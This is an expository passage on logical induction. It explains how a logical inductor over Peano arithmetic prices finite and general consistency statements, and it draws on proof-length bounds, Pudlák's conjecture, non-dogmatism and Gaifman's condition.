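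One example is a sequence of theories that Alan Turing studied in 1939. The first theory is PA, the second is PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", the third adds the axiom that the second is consistent, and so on. If PA is sound, all the added axioms are true, so every theory in the sequence is consistent, and each is stronger than the one before. A single short program can construct the sequence up to any given point, so describing the nth theory takes little more than the numeral for n. The theory for day 1,000 is 999 steps above PA, and the prices still approach $1 as the theories get stronger.

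No program can list all the consistent theories without including any inconsistent ones. For any program q, another program can list a few consistent axioms that refute 0=1, then run q and add 0=1 as an axiom if q halts. The resulting theory is consistent exactly when q never halts. If a program could list exactly the consistent theories, running it alongside q would solve the halting problem, because either q would halt or its theory would appear on the list. So the theorem applies to each efficiently computable family of consistent theories separately, and the prices may take much longer to rise for one family than for another.

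### Assuming consistency until refuted

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the theorems on trust are "unimpressive" by themselves, because a much simpler rule satisfies them. The rule prices every consistency statement at $1 until a search finds a contradiction in the theory, and at zero after that. If a theory is consistent, the rule's price is right from the first day, whereas a logical inductor may take a very long time to reach a high price. The rule's price for any inconsistent theory eventually drops to zero, because the 
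theory has a contradiction of finite length that the search will reach.

Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar remark about halting in their shorter paper. A function can correctly predict that every halting program will halt by assigning probability 1 to every sentence. The hard part is separating the programs that halt from those that don't.

The rule's weakness is that it doesn't use evidence from other theories. Suppose the shortest contradiction in some theory has 10^100 symbols. An exhaustive search would have to test more strings than any physical computer could, and the rule would keep the price at $1 until the search found a contradiction. The price for this theory would start at $1 even if a million similar theories had already turned out to be inconsistent.

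### Rejecting inconsistent theories

Logical inductors do better on such families. Let Γ′_1, Γ′_2, Γ′_3, … now be an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P_n("Γ′_n is inconsistent") → 1 and P_n("Γ′_n is consistent") → 0 as n → ∞.

The sentences "Γ′_n is inconsistent" and "Γ′_n is consistent" place no limit on the length of the contradiction. Suppose every Γ′_n is inconsistent. Then for each n, some finite string is a proof of a contradiction in Γ′_n, and Γ can verify that proof, so Γ proves the first sentence and refutes the second. Both sentences are quick to write, so by provability induction the inductor's probabilities approach 1 for the first and 0 for the second as n grows.

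The very slow program from the previous section, which always outputs 0, 1 or 2, provides an example. Let Γ′_n be PA plus the axiom "the output on input n is not 0, 1 or 2". PA can disprove this axiom with a record of the program's run, so every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. The axiom fits on one line, but unless there is a shortcut, the contradiction is at least as long as the record of the run, which may have more than Ackermann(n,n) steps. The inductor's price for "Γ′_n is consistent" on day n approaches zero, possibly long before the run on input n ends.

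The rule of assuming consistency would keep that price at $1 until the run ended, and a trader could exploit this by selling one share of "Γ′_n is consistent" for $1 on each day n. The trader risks nothing, because it never owes more than the dollar it received for a share, and it keeps that dollar each time a run ends and exposes a contradiction. Its profits have no upper limit, so the rule is not a logical inductor.

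The trust theorem is about finite consistency statements, while the distrust theorem is about general ones. So a contrived rule could satisfy both by pricing every unrefuted finite consistency statement at $1 and every general consistency statement at $0.

Provability induction also excludes this rule. For a sequence of inconsistent theories, let f(n) be the length of the first contradiction that an exhaustive search of Γ′_n finds. This f is computable because every search succeeds. Γ refutes each sentence Con(Γ′_n)("f(n)"), so the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches zero. The contrived rule would price each sentence at $1 until the search was over.

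The choice of f matters. Suppose that each Γ′_n is inconsistent, but its shortest contradiction has more than 10^n symbols. Then "Γ′_n has no contradiction with 10^n or fewer symbols" and "Γ′_n is inconsistent" are both true, and their prices both approach $1.

The advantage over the simple rule also depends on having infinitely many different theories. Suppose that ZFC were inconsistent and its shortest contradiction had 10^100 symbols. The theorem applies to the constant sequence ZFC, ZFC, ZFC, …, so the price of "ZFC is inconsistent" would approach $1. But the price could stay low until the deductive process listed a refutation and rise only afterwards, just as it would under the simple rule. In a varied sequence, the deductive process refutes some theories while others are still unresolved, and traders who sold shares in the refuted theories' consistency early make a profit. A single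 theory provides only one such event, and a logical inductor can afford to lose money on it.

### When consistent and inconsistent theories are mixed

Neither theorem covers a sequence that mixes consistent and inconsistent theories, but if a fast program can tell which are which, each theorem applies to its own part. For example, if the even-numbered theories are inconsistent and the odd-numbered ones are consistent, each half is an efficiently computable sequence, so the prices will alternate between nearly $0 and nearly $1.

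The harder case is a sequence that mixes consistent and inconsistent theories in a way no fast program can sort. *Logical Induction* does not give an example with theories, but one follows from its theorem on sequences that look random. Let T_n be PA plus the axiom "digit number Ackermann(n,n) of π is not 7". Since the digit can be computed, PA proves whether or not it is 7. If it is not, T_n has the same theorems as PA and is consistent if PA is. If it is, T_n is inconsistent.

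The sentence "T_n is consistent" does not work here, because the theorem on random-looking sequences requires the base theory to settle every sentence in the sequence. When the digit is not 7, PA cannot prove "T_n is consistent" if PA is itself consistent, since that proof would yield a proof of Con(PA). A finite consistency statement avoids the problem if its length limit is large enough to include the refutation of T_n when the digit is 7. PA can prove the digit's value by computing it. Let f(n) be the length of that proof plus the number of symbols needed to state the new axiom and derive a contradiction if the two conflict. Then, assuming PA is consistent, Con(T_n)("f(n)") is true exactly when the digit is not 7. PA can settle this statement by a finite search, and the statement is quick to write.

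What remains is to say exactly what "random-looking" means. Garrabrant and colleagues define it with weights. A test gives each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. An efficient program must be able to write down the rule for each weight, which may depend on the day and, continuously, on the market prices so far. Let t_i be 1 if Γ proves the ith sentence and 0 if Γ refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such test,

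(w_1 t_1 + … + w_n t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) → p as n → ∞.

If every weight is 0 or 1, a test selects some of the sentences. The condition then means that no efficient test can select an infinite subsequence whose long-run proportion of true sentences differs from that of the whole sequence. If independent tosses of a biased coin determined which sentences were true, the sequence would meet the condition with probability 1.

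The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies states that if an efficiently computable sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. Garrabrant and colleagues apply it to the claim that the Ackermann(n,n)th digit of π is 7. They assume that no efficient test can predict these digits, even with access to the market's prices, and conclude that the price approaches 10 cents. On the same assumption, the sentences Con(T_n)("f(n)") are pseudorandom with frequency 0.9, so their prices approach 90 cents.

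### Why the price settles at 90 cents

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 of these theories are consistent. The table shows the result of trading one share in each of 1,000 finite consistency statements at different prices, once all the digits are known.

| Price per share | Trade | Cash at the time of trading | Value of the shares once settled | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | Buy | −$800 | $900 | $100 |
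| $0.90 | Buy or sell | −$900 or $900 | $900 or −$900 | $0 |
| $1.00 | Sell | $1,000 | −$900 | $100 |

The last row shows that assuming consistency, which means charging $1 for every share, would lose 10 cents on average.

The full proof must also show that a trader can make these profits at limited risk while trading only on days when the price is wrong. Suppose the price is below 80 cents on infinitely many days. A trader like the one in the proof of provability induction buys on those days, for at most 85 cents a share. The amounts it buys vary continuously with the prices and add up to infinity, so they can serve as the weights in a test of pseudorandomness. By the definition of pseudorandomness, the proportion of its shares that pay out must approach 90%.

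Eventually this proportion stays above 87.5%, so the trader gains at least 2.5 cents a share on average. As before, it never holds more than one unsettled share, so its possible losses are bounded while its profit grows without limit. A similar trader sells when the price is too high. Garrabrant and colleagues derive provability induction as the special case in which p is 1, since in a sequence of theorems every sentence tested is true.

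A price of 90 cents is accurate for the family as a whole, but on day n the price is close to 90 cents whether T_n is consistent or not, so it doesn't help anyone avoid the inconsistent theories. The price of Con(T_n)("f(n)") eventually goes to $1 or to zero, because PA settles the statement. But the theorem on inconsistent theories guarantees an early low price only when a fast program can generate those theories without including consistent ones, which here would require predicting the digits.

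Prices that do not distinguish between theories can still reflect logical relations between them. For each n, consider ten theories, each of which adds to PA a different claim about digit number Ackermann(n,n), from the claim that it is 0 to the claim that it is 9. If PA is consistent, exactly one of the ten is consistent. If the limit is long enough, PA can prove that exactly one of their ten finite consistency statements is true. By another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, the prices of these statements on day n must then add up to nearly $1 when n is large, even if the digits are predictable. If the digits are pseudorandom and equally frequent, each statement's price is about 10 cents.

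### Theories that stand or fall together

So far the inconsistent theories have been scattered evenly through the sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues also consider sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false. We can cluster theories in the same way if every theory in the kth cluster adds to PA the axiom "digit number Ackermann(k,k) of π is even", along with some harmless axiom of its own. The theories in a cluster are then either all consistent or all inconsistent.

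The proportion of consistent theories in this sequence need not converge. If the cluster of 1,000 is consistent, at least 90% of the first 1,111 theories are consistent. If the next cluster, of 10,000, is inconsistent, the proportion falls to 10% or less. The sequence is therefore not pseudorandom in the sense defined above, so the simple theorem does not apply.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a more general theorem for such cases. It is limited to patient tests, which put limited total weight on the days between any day n and some much later day, by which the earlier answers can be known. A patient test cannot put much weight on any one cluster, so the clusters count roughly as separate coin tosses. If half the digits are even and patient tests cannot predict which ones, the price of each finite consistency statement approaches 50 cents.

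That price can look badly wrong for a long time. The inductor may price every statement in the cluster of 10,000 at about 50 cents, and then all 10,000 theories may turn out to be inconsistent. Familiar theories are linked in a similar way, though only in one direction. A contradiction in ZFC would also be a contradiction in every theory that extends it, but a contradiction in an extension might come from the added axioms alone.

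## How far does the belief run ahead of proof?

On day n, the example deductive process used so far lists every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A sentence whose shortest proof has a million characters joins the list on day 1,000,000, so an inductor that prices it near $1 on day 1,000 is 999,000 days ahead. The lead therefore depends on the length of the shortest proofs of finite consistency statements. The exhaustive search described earlier gives very long proofs. Much shorter ones exist, but there is a limit to how short they can be.

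### The shortest proofs of finite consistency

Harvey Friedman found the first such limit in an unpublished 1979 manuscript and asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that they do. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) gives both results with their conditions.

The lower bound applies to any consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms are quick to verify. For each such theory there is a number ε > 0 such that every proof of Con(T)(k) from T has more than k^ε symbols. The upper bound applies if T also has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of its own objects. Then there is a polynomial p such that T proves Con(T)(k) in at most p(k) symbols. Pudlák extended the upper bound to theories whose axioms follow certain patterns, including PA and ZFC, which have infinitely many axioms. The sentence Con(T)(k)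 is far shorter than its proofs because it writes k in binary and so has only about log k symbols.

The lower bound comes from a version of Gödel's argument that accounts for proof length. For each k, the diagonal lemma yields a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "no proof of D from T has k or fewer symbols". Suppose D did have a proof that short. T could verify it step by step and so prove that it exists, which contradicts D. If verifying a proof of k symbols takes about k² symbols, T would then prove a contradiction in about k² symbols. Since T is consistent, D has no proof with k or fewer symbols.

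By the same reasoning, T can prove in a few lines that if it has no contradiction of about k² symbols, then D holds. Adding those lines to a proof of Con(T)(k²) gives a proof of D. Every proof of D has more than k symbols, so a proof of Con(T)(k²) must have at least nearly k. Setting m = k², a proof of Con(T)(m) needs at least about √m symbols.

The exponent depends on the length of the verification step. In *Goedel's Second*, Friedman (2017) recalls that in 1979 he assumed this length was quadratic and used the step twice, which gave a lower bound of the fourth root of k. He now expects the length to be only slightly more than k, which would bring the lower bound close to k. Pudlák obtained a lower bound of k/(log k)², up to a constant factor, for a proof system with an extra rule for naming an object once its existence is proved.

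The proof of the upper bound avoids the exhaustive search by using truth. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and a proof with k symbols can only contain formulas up to a complexity set by k. PA can then show that its axioms up to that complexity are true and that the rules of proof preserve truth. Every line of such a proof is therefore true, so no line can be 0=1. Each step of this argument has a proof of polynomial length. But the definition of truth changes with k, so the argument gives a different proof for each k rather than a single proof of the general statement.

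*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the lower bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved "for every k, Con(T)(k)", substituting a numeral for k would give a proof of each instance with only about log k symbols, which is less than k^ε when k is large.

### The lead on a given day

For f(n) = n, these bounds do not guarantee that the belief runs ahead of proof. The deductive process lists Con(PA)(n) by day p(n). If p(n) were n³, the sentence for day 100 would be on the list by day 1,000,000, but a lower bound of √n symbols allows it to be there by day 10. According to *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories* (Krajíček and Pudlák, 1989), a program can construct the proofs in polynomial time for theories with finitely many axioms. An efficient trader could then write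 out the proof for day n without waiting for the deductive process.

For faster-growing functions, the belief is guaranteed to run ahead of proof. Suppose a proposed output of f is quick to check and PA proves that f has an output for every input. Pudlák shows that there is then a δ > 0 such that every proof of Con(PA)("f(n)") from PA has at least f(n)^δ symbols. The table applies this bound to f(n) = 2^n with two possible values of δ.

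| Day n | Proof length covered, 2^n | Symbols needed if δ = 1/4 | Symbols needed if δ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 34 million | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^301 | 1.8 × 10^75 | 3.3 × 10^150 |

By day 1,000, the process has listed theorems with proofs of up to 1,000 characters. Even with the smaller exponent, it cannot list the sentence for that day before about day 10^75. The values of δ are illustrative, because the theorem does not give one. Friedman wrote in 2017 that the hard numbers for formal systems close to mathematical practice were still unclear. Belief's lead over proof is at most exponential in n, because the upper bound is a polynomial in 2^n.

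With f(n) = Ackermann(n,n), the gap on day 4 is already too large to write out in digits, because taking the fourth root of Ackermann(4,4) only divides its number of digits by about four.

The lead can exceed any computable function h. For any such h, there is an f that grows faster than a high enough power of h and whose outputs are quick to check. For large n, every proof of Con(PA)("f(n)") then has more than h(n) symbols, so the deductive process does not list the sentence until after day h(n). The inductor's price for it on day n still approaches $1.

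Pudlák shows that PA needs only about log n symbols to prove "PA proves Con(PA)("f(n)")", for the same functions f. The argument is that if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if it is consistent, a finite search verifies the statement. So for large n, the deductive process has output the statement that a proof exists by day n, although the proof itself may be too long to fit in the physical universe. This statement does not replace the proof, because PA cannot in general infer A from "PA proves A".

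The lead also depends on the choice of deductive process. Someone who assumes that PA is consistent could write a process that lists Con(PA)("f(n)") on day n. If the assumption is correct, the process lists only theorems, as the definition requires, and an inductor that uses it has no lead on these sentences. The table gives the lead over a process that lists theorems in order of proof length.

### Pudlák's conjecture about stronger theories

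ZFC proves Con(PA), so it proves Con(PA)(k) by substitution, in about log k symbols. PA has no comparable shortcut for Con(ZFC)(k). The truth argument would need a definition of truth under which PA could prove ZFC's axioms true, and PA has no such definition if ZFC is consistent. The obvious remaining proof is the exhaustive search, whose length is exponential in k.

Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, conjectures that for every theory S there is a consistent theory T such that no polynomial in k bounds the length of the shortest proofs of Con(T)(k) from S. In a sharper form of the conjecture, every consistent T that proves S consistent has this property. This form would apply to S = PA and T = ZFC.

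Even the weaker form would settle whether NP equals coNP, a central question of complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. "Does T have a contradiction with k or fewer symbols?" belongs to NP if we measure shortness against k, because the contradiction is the certificate. A "no" answer has no equally obvious certificate.

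If NP and coNP were equal, such certificates would exist, and Pudlák shows how to build a theory out of them. Its axioms are true sentences of a certain kind, including finite consistency statements, each padded with enough harmless symbols to encode its certificate so that a program can recognize the axioms quickly. This theory would have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements of every consistent theory, which the conjecture rules out. The conjecture therefore implies that NP and coNP differ. It also implies that P, the class of questions a program can answer quickly, differs from NP, because P contains the opposite of each of its questions and NP then does not.

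Krajíček and Pudlák showed that, for theories with finitely many axioms, the conjecture fails if and only if propositional logic has an optimal proof system, meaning one whose shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. They note that if the conjecture failed and the polynomials were small, Hilbert's program would be possible in a modified, finite form. *An Oracle Separating Conjectures about Incompleteness in the Finite Domain* (2019) similarly describes the conjecture's failure as making a weak version of the program possible.

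A theory that merely proves more than S may not be strong enough for the conjecture. Pudlák reports that Pavel Hrubeš proved this for suitable S by constructing a true sentence that S cannot prove but that can be added to S without contradiction. S still has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of the extended theory. Hrubeš's sentence is artificial, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) gives a more natural example.

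Freund and Pakhomov's example divides PA into fragments, where fragment x allows induction only for formulas up to a complexity that grows with x. Con(PA) is equivalent to the consistency of every fragment. Slow consistency is the weaker statement that fragment x is consistent whenever F(x) has a value, where F grows too fast for PA to prove that it has a value for every x. PA does not prove slow consistency, and PA with slow consistency added does not prove Con(PA). Freund and Pakhomov show that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA with slow consistency added. They also show that their method fails when Con(PA) replaces slow consistency, so it cannot refute the conjecture. In 2017 they described the question for T and T + Con(T) as open, and observed that the expected answer would imply that NP and coNP differ.

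The conjecture also matters to someone who doubts PA but accepts a weaker system S. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that if short proofs are impossible, any proof in S that this person can read will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. Such a proof might not persuade them to stop looking for a contradiction in PA.

For an inductor over PA, the sharper conjecture would guarantee that belief runs ahead of proof even when f(n) = n. The deductive process lists Con(PA)(n) within polynomially many days, but if the conjecture is true, listing Con(ZFC)(n) takes longer than any given polynomial for infinitely many n. If ZFC is consistent, the price of Con(ZFC)(n) on day n approaches $1 whether or not the conjecture is true.

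### The lead has no timetable

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees have poor convergence bounds. The trader behind provability induction, which waits for each proof before buying again, illustrates this. If f(n) = 2^n and δ = 1/4, a share bought on day 20 has no proof before day 32, one bought on day 32 has none before day 256, and one bought on day 256 has none before about day 1.8 × 10^19. If the trader then buys a fourth share, its proof appears on a day whose number has more than a quintillion digits. Each purchase guarantees a profit of 10 cents, so by then the trader has a guaranteed profit of only 40 cents.

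The criterion limits how many such purchases there can be. If the trader can never make more than $100 on a particular market, it can complete at most 1,000 purchases that each earn at least 10 cents. But the last of them may come at any time, so the limit doesn't determine when the mistakes end.

No program can calculate the date from the axioms of every theory. If a theory T is consistent, the price of Con(T)(n) on day n approaches $1. If T is inconsistent and its shortest contradiction has c symbols, then Con(T)(n) is false from day c on, PA refutes it, and the price approaches zero. Suppose a program could compute, for every T, a day w(T) from which the price stays above 50 cents if T is consistent and below 50 cents if it is not. Then anyone could decide whether T is consistent by computing w(T) and looking up the price on that day, but no program can decide consistency for every theory.

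No program can decide which theories are consistent, because such a program would solve the halting problem, as the previous section showed. Therefore, no computable waiting time is right for every theory. This holds for every logical inductor over PA.

The argument requires w to be right about inconsistent theories as well as consistent ones. If w guaranteed only that the prices for consistent theories are high from day w(T) on, it could not be used to decide whether a theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory whose shortest proof of a contradiction is very long could also have a high price on that day.

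For a single theory, a correct waiting time exists, but it may be impossible to verify. Suppose ZFC proved that day N was a correct waiting time for ZFC itself, in the sense just described. ZFC could also prove what the price of Con(ZFC)(N) is on day N. If the price was above 50 cents, ZFC would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. If the price was below 50 cents, ZFC would prove its own inconsistency. So if ZFC is sound, it does not prove any particular day to be a correct waiting time.

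### Ruining the beliefs on finitely many days

The earlier example of a logical inductor with every price at zero on day 23 is one case of a general theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations.

The reason is easiest to see when each day's prices form a finite list, as in their algorithm. Suppose a trader exploits the altered market. Another trader can copy its orders on all the unaltered days and make no trades on the altered ones. If the copied orders depend on altered prices, the copy's program can include those prices, since there are only finitely many. The two traders' net worths differ only by what the original gained or lost on the altered days, which is bounded. The copy therefore exploits the unaltered market, which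 is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

Any logical inductor over PA remains one if its prices for all finite consistency statements are changed to $0 for the first 10^100 days, and every theorem about trust still applies to it. The same is true if those prices are all changed to $1, even for theories already known to be inconsistent. To learn anything about the price on day 1,000, one would have to study the particular algorithm that produced it.

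## How probable does it find the general claim of consistency?

Changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days does not change their limits. So no theorem fixes the price of "PA is consistent" on day 1,000, but one does restrict its limiting probability. Under this result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism, P_∞(φ) is less than 1 if Γ does not prove φ, and greater than 0 if Γ does not refute φ.

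If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes "PA is consistent". The limiting probability of this general statement is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, although every finite consistency statement has limiting probability 1.

### A trader that buys at ever lower prices

The trader behind provability induction waits for proofs, so it cannot enforce this result. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a different trader that does not need proofs. Suppose Γ does not refute φ, but the price of φ falls towards zero. The trader starts with $1 and buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on.

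| Shares bought | Price of the latest share is below | Total spent is below | Highest possible net worth is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $0.125 | $0.875 | $2.125 |
| 10 | $0.001 | $1 | $9 |
| 1,000 | 10^−301 dollars | $1 | $999 |

Since Γ does not refute φ, there is a plausible assignment on every day that makes φ true and each share worth $1. The trader's possible losses never exceed $1, but its possible gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market. The price of φ on a logical inductor therefore cannot approach zero. (As before, the trader buys fractions of shares to keep its orders continuous.)

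The limiting probability of "PA is consistent" is strictly between 0 and 1. Taking φ to be this sentence shows that its probability is above 0. Taking φ to be "PA is inconsistent" shows that the negation's probability is also above 0, and the two probabilities add up to 1.

The trader that buys shares of "PA is inconsistent" counts as exploiting the market even if PA is consistent and the shares are worthless. The definition of exploitation values shares by what they could be worth, and no finite list of PA's theorems rules out a later contradiction. The inductor's lasting doubt about PA comes from this feature of the definition, not from any evidence against PA.

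Statisticians have a similar principle, Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that can be logically proved or disproved. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A logical inductor can violate the rule on any particular day, but its limiting probabilities satisfy it.

Even for a consistent theory, the price of the general consistency claim can depend on whether the theory is sound. Let Γ be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the consistent but unsound theory from the first section. Γ proves its own inconsistency, so the price of "Γ is consistent" goes to zero. But Γ is in fact consistent, so the price of Con(Γ)("f(n)") on day n goes to $1 for every computable f. The inductor's probability that a contradiction exists therefore goes to 1, and so does its probability on day n that any such contradiction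 is longer than f(n) symbols.

### How far from 0 and 1?

Non-dogmatism does not say where between 0 and 1 the value lies. Garrabrant and colleagues give a lower bound that depends on how complicated the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. For each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every φ that Γ does not refute,

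P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

and for every φ that Γ does not prove,

P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

They call these the Occam bounds, because simpler sentences get more generous ones.

The proof gives each sentence φ a budget of 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars. These budgets add up to at most $1. To see this, imagine choosing the bits of a program by tossing a coin. A program of 100 bits comes up with probability 2^(−100), and no two programs can come up at once, so the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. The kth trader buys up to k+1 shares of each sentence whenever their price is low enough for the budget to cover them. If no constant C worked, every one of these traders would at some point hold k+1 shares of an unrefuted sentence, with a possible profit of at least k dollars and at most $1 at risk. (A trader cannot compute κ exactly, but it can find better and better estimates by running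 more programs for longer.)

Each of these traders may have only limited gains, so the last step combines them. One way is to run trader 4 at half size, trader 16 at a quarter, trader 64 at an eighth, and so on. The combined trader still risks at most $1, but its possible profits are at least $2, $4, $8 and so on, before subtracting at most $1 for the other traders' losses, so it would exploit the market.

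The bounds on the limiting probability of "PA is consistent" are weak. If the shortest program that prints the sentence had 1,000 bits, the probability would be at least C × 10^(−301), but the theorem gives no value for C and rules out neither 10% nor 99.9%. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the limiting probability need not be particularly high.

### Stronger theories are less probably consistent

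Assuming ZFC is consistent, the sentence "ZFC is consistent" has a lower limiting probability than "PA is consistent". It cannot have a higher one, because PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then PA is too, since a contradiction in PA would also give one in ZFC. The two probabilities cannot be equal either. PA does not prove that the consistency of PA implies that of ZFC, so it does not refute "PA is consistent and ZFC is not". By non-dogmatism, this sentence has a positive limiting probability, which equals the difference between the other two.

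An inductor over PA thus assigns, in the limit, the same probability to each finite consistency statement for ZFC as for PA, but a lower probability to the general claim that ZFC is consistent than to the same claim about PA. This likewise holds along Turing's sequence of ever stronger theories, where the limiting probability of consistency drops at every step if PA is sound.

If PA is sound, these drops never take the probability below some fixed positive value. The Occam bounds are too weak to show this, because only finitely many sentences have complexity below any given number, and so the bounds shrink towards zero along the sequence. It follows instead from a stronger theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, uniform non-dogmatism. Suppose a program can list the sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and that all of them together are consistent with Γ. Then there is a single ε > 0 such that P_∞(φ_n)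 ≥ ε for every n. The consistency statements for Turing's theories meet this condition if PA is sound, because they are then all true.

The proof again uses a family of traders. The kth trader buys shares of sentences in the sequence whenever they cost less than 1/(k+1) dollars, up to a total of k+1 shares and $1 spent. Since the sentences are jointly consistent, there is always a plausible assignment that makes all its shares worth $1 each.

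Uniform non-dogmatism matters for any theory with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor that starts from pure logic has a limiting probability for the first n axioms together that stays above a fixed positive number, however large n is. If an inductor instead treated the axioms as independent coin tosses, the probability that they were all true would be about one in a million for the first twenty and zero for the whole set.

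### Certainty about every case without certainty about all

In ordinary probability theory, if each event in a sequence has probability 1, so does the event that they all happen. It may therefore still seem wrong for a distribution to give probability 1 to each of infinitely many cases but less than 1 to the statement that covers them all.

This is true of P_∞ as well, since every completion of PA contains all the finite consistency statements. But the general statement is stronger, because it also rules out non-standard proofs of a contradiction. If P_∞("PA is consistent") is 0.6, for example, then 40% of the probability belongs to completions that allow such proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the doubt to the deductive process, which never produces evidence against non-standard numbers.

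### Gaifman's condition

A distribution could avoid the gap by obeying a further rule, which Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964. For every formula ψ(x),

P("for every x, ψ(x)") = lim P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n → ∞.

Gaifman's condition requires the probability of a general statement to equal the limit of the probability that its first n instances are all true, as n grows. It would require P("PA is consistent") to be 1, since the conjunction of any finite number of finite consistency statements has probability 1.

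Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, argue for Gaifman's condition because they want observations to be able to confirm general hypotheses. Without it, someone could become certain of every instance of a law and still give the law a probability of 60%. They prove that some distributions satisfy the condition, but also that it conflicts with a strong form of non-dogmatism, on which every sentence that has a model gets a positive probability. For example, "PA is inconsistent" has a model in which PA's axioms hold, so non-dogmatism requires a positive probability for it, whereas Gaifman's condition requires zero.

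Hutter and colleagues respond by weakening non-dogmatism. But Gaifman's condition has a further drawback for arithmetic, since any coherent distribution that satisfies it and gives probability 1 to PA's axioms also gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic.

The proof is by induction on the number of unbounded quantifiers at the front of a sentence. PA proves every true sentence with only bounded quantifiers, because a finite computation settles it, so these sentences have probability 1. Now suppose that all true sentences with up to m unbounded quantifiers at the front have probability 1, and consider a true sentence with m + 1.

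- If it has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", then ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on are all true and have probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, so does the general statement.
- If it has the form "there is an x such that ψ(x)", then some instance, say ψ(7), is true and has probability 1. Since ψ(7) implies the sentence, the sentence has probability 1 as well.

PA proves that every arithmetical sentence is equivalent to one with its unbounded quantifiers at the front, so the argument applies to every arithmetical sentence. False sentences get probability 0 because their negations are true and get probability 1, so such a distribution has no uncertainty about arithmetic.

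No computable sequence of prices can converge to $1 on every true sentence of arithmetic and $0 on every false one. If one did, a sentence would be true exactly when its price eventually stayed above 50 cents. Arithmetic can express "there is a day after which the price of φ stays above 50 cents", since each day's price is the output of a program. By the diagonal lemma, there would then be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price does not eventually stay above 50 cents. If it were true, its price would converge to $1, which would make it false. If it were false, its price would converge to $0, which would make it true. This is Alfred Tarski's argument that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

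Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the same conclusion from the philosophy of science. They ask whether one system of probabilities can cover a language rich enough for science and still be accessible to a reasoner, two demands they take from Hilary Putnam. An earlier framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir gives every arithmetical truth probability 1 from the start. Mercier and colleagues use Tarski's theorem to show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. When they replace truth with provability, arithmetic can define some of the resulting probabilities, but no program can compute them.

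The limiting probabilities of a logical inductor over PA are also uncomputable, although a program can compute the prices for each day. Suppose a program could estimate every P_∞(φ) to within 1/4. Another program, d, could use it to estimate the probability of "d outputs 1", then output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. PA can verify what d does, so the true limiting probability is 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The estimate is therefore wrong by at least 1/2.

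### What certainty about true general statements would cost

Part of Gaifman's condition is enough for certainty about consistency. "PA is consistent" is a Π1 statement, meaning that it has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a finite computation settles each instance ψ(x). If an inductor gave every true Π1 statement limiting probability 1, it would become certain of the consistency of every consistent theory, including those stronger than its own.

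Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a drawback to this at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their result concerns Π2 statements, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x,y)", where a finite computation settles each instance of ψ. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that if an agent's probability for a true Π1 statement converges to 1 as the agent sees unboundedly many examples, and its probabilities have some plausible coherence properties, then the agent must assign "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short true Π2 statements. The theorem applies to computable probabilities that converge.

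A self-referential sentence shows how this happens. Suppose a computable sequence of prices converges and gives every true Π1 statement limiting probability 1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a Π2 sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "for every day N, there is a day n ≥ N on which the price of L is below 1 cent".

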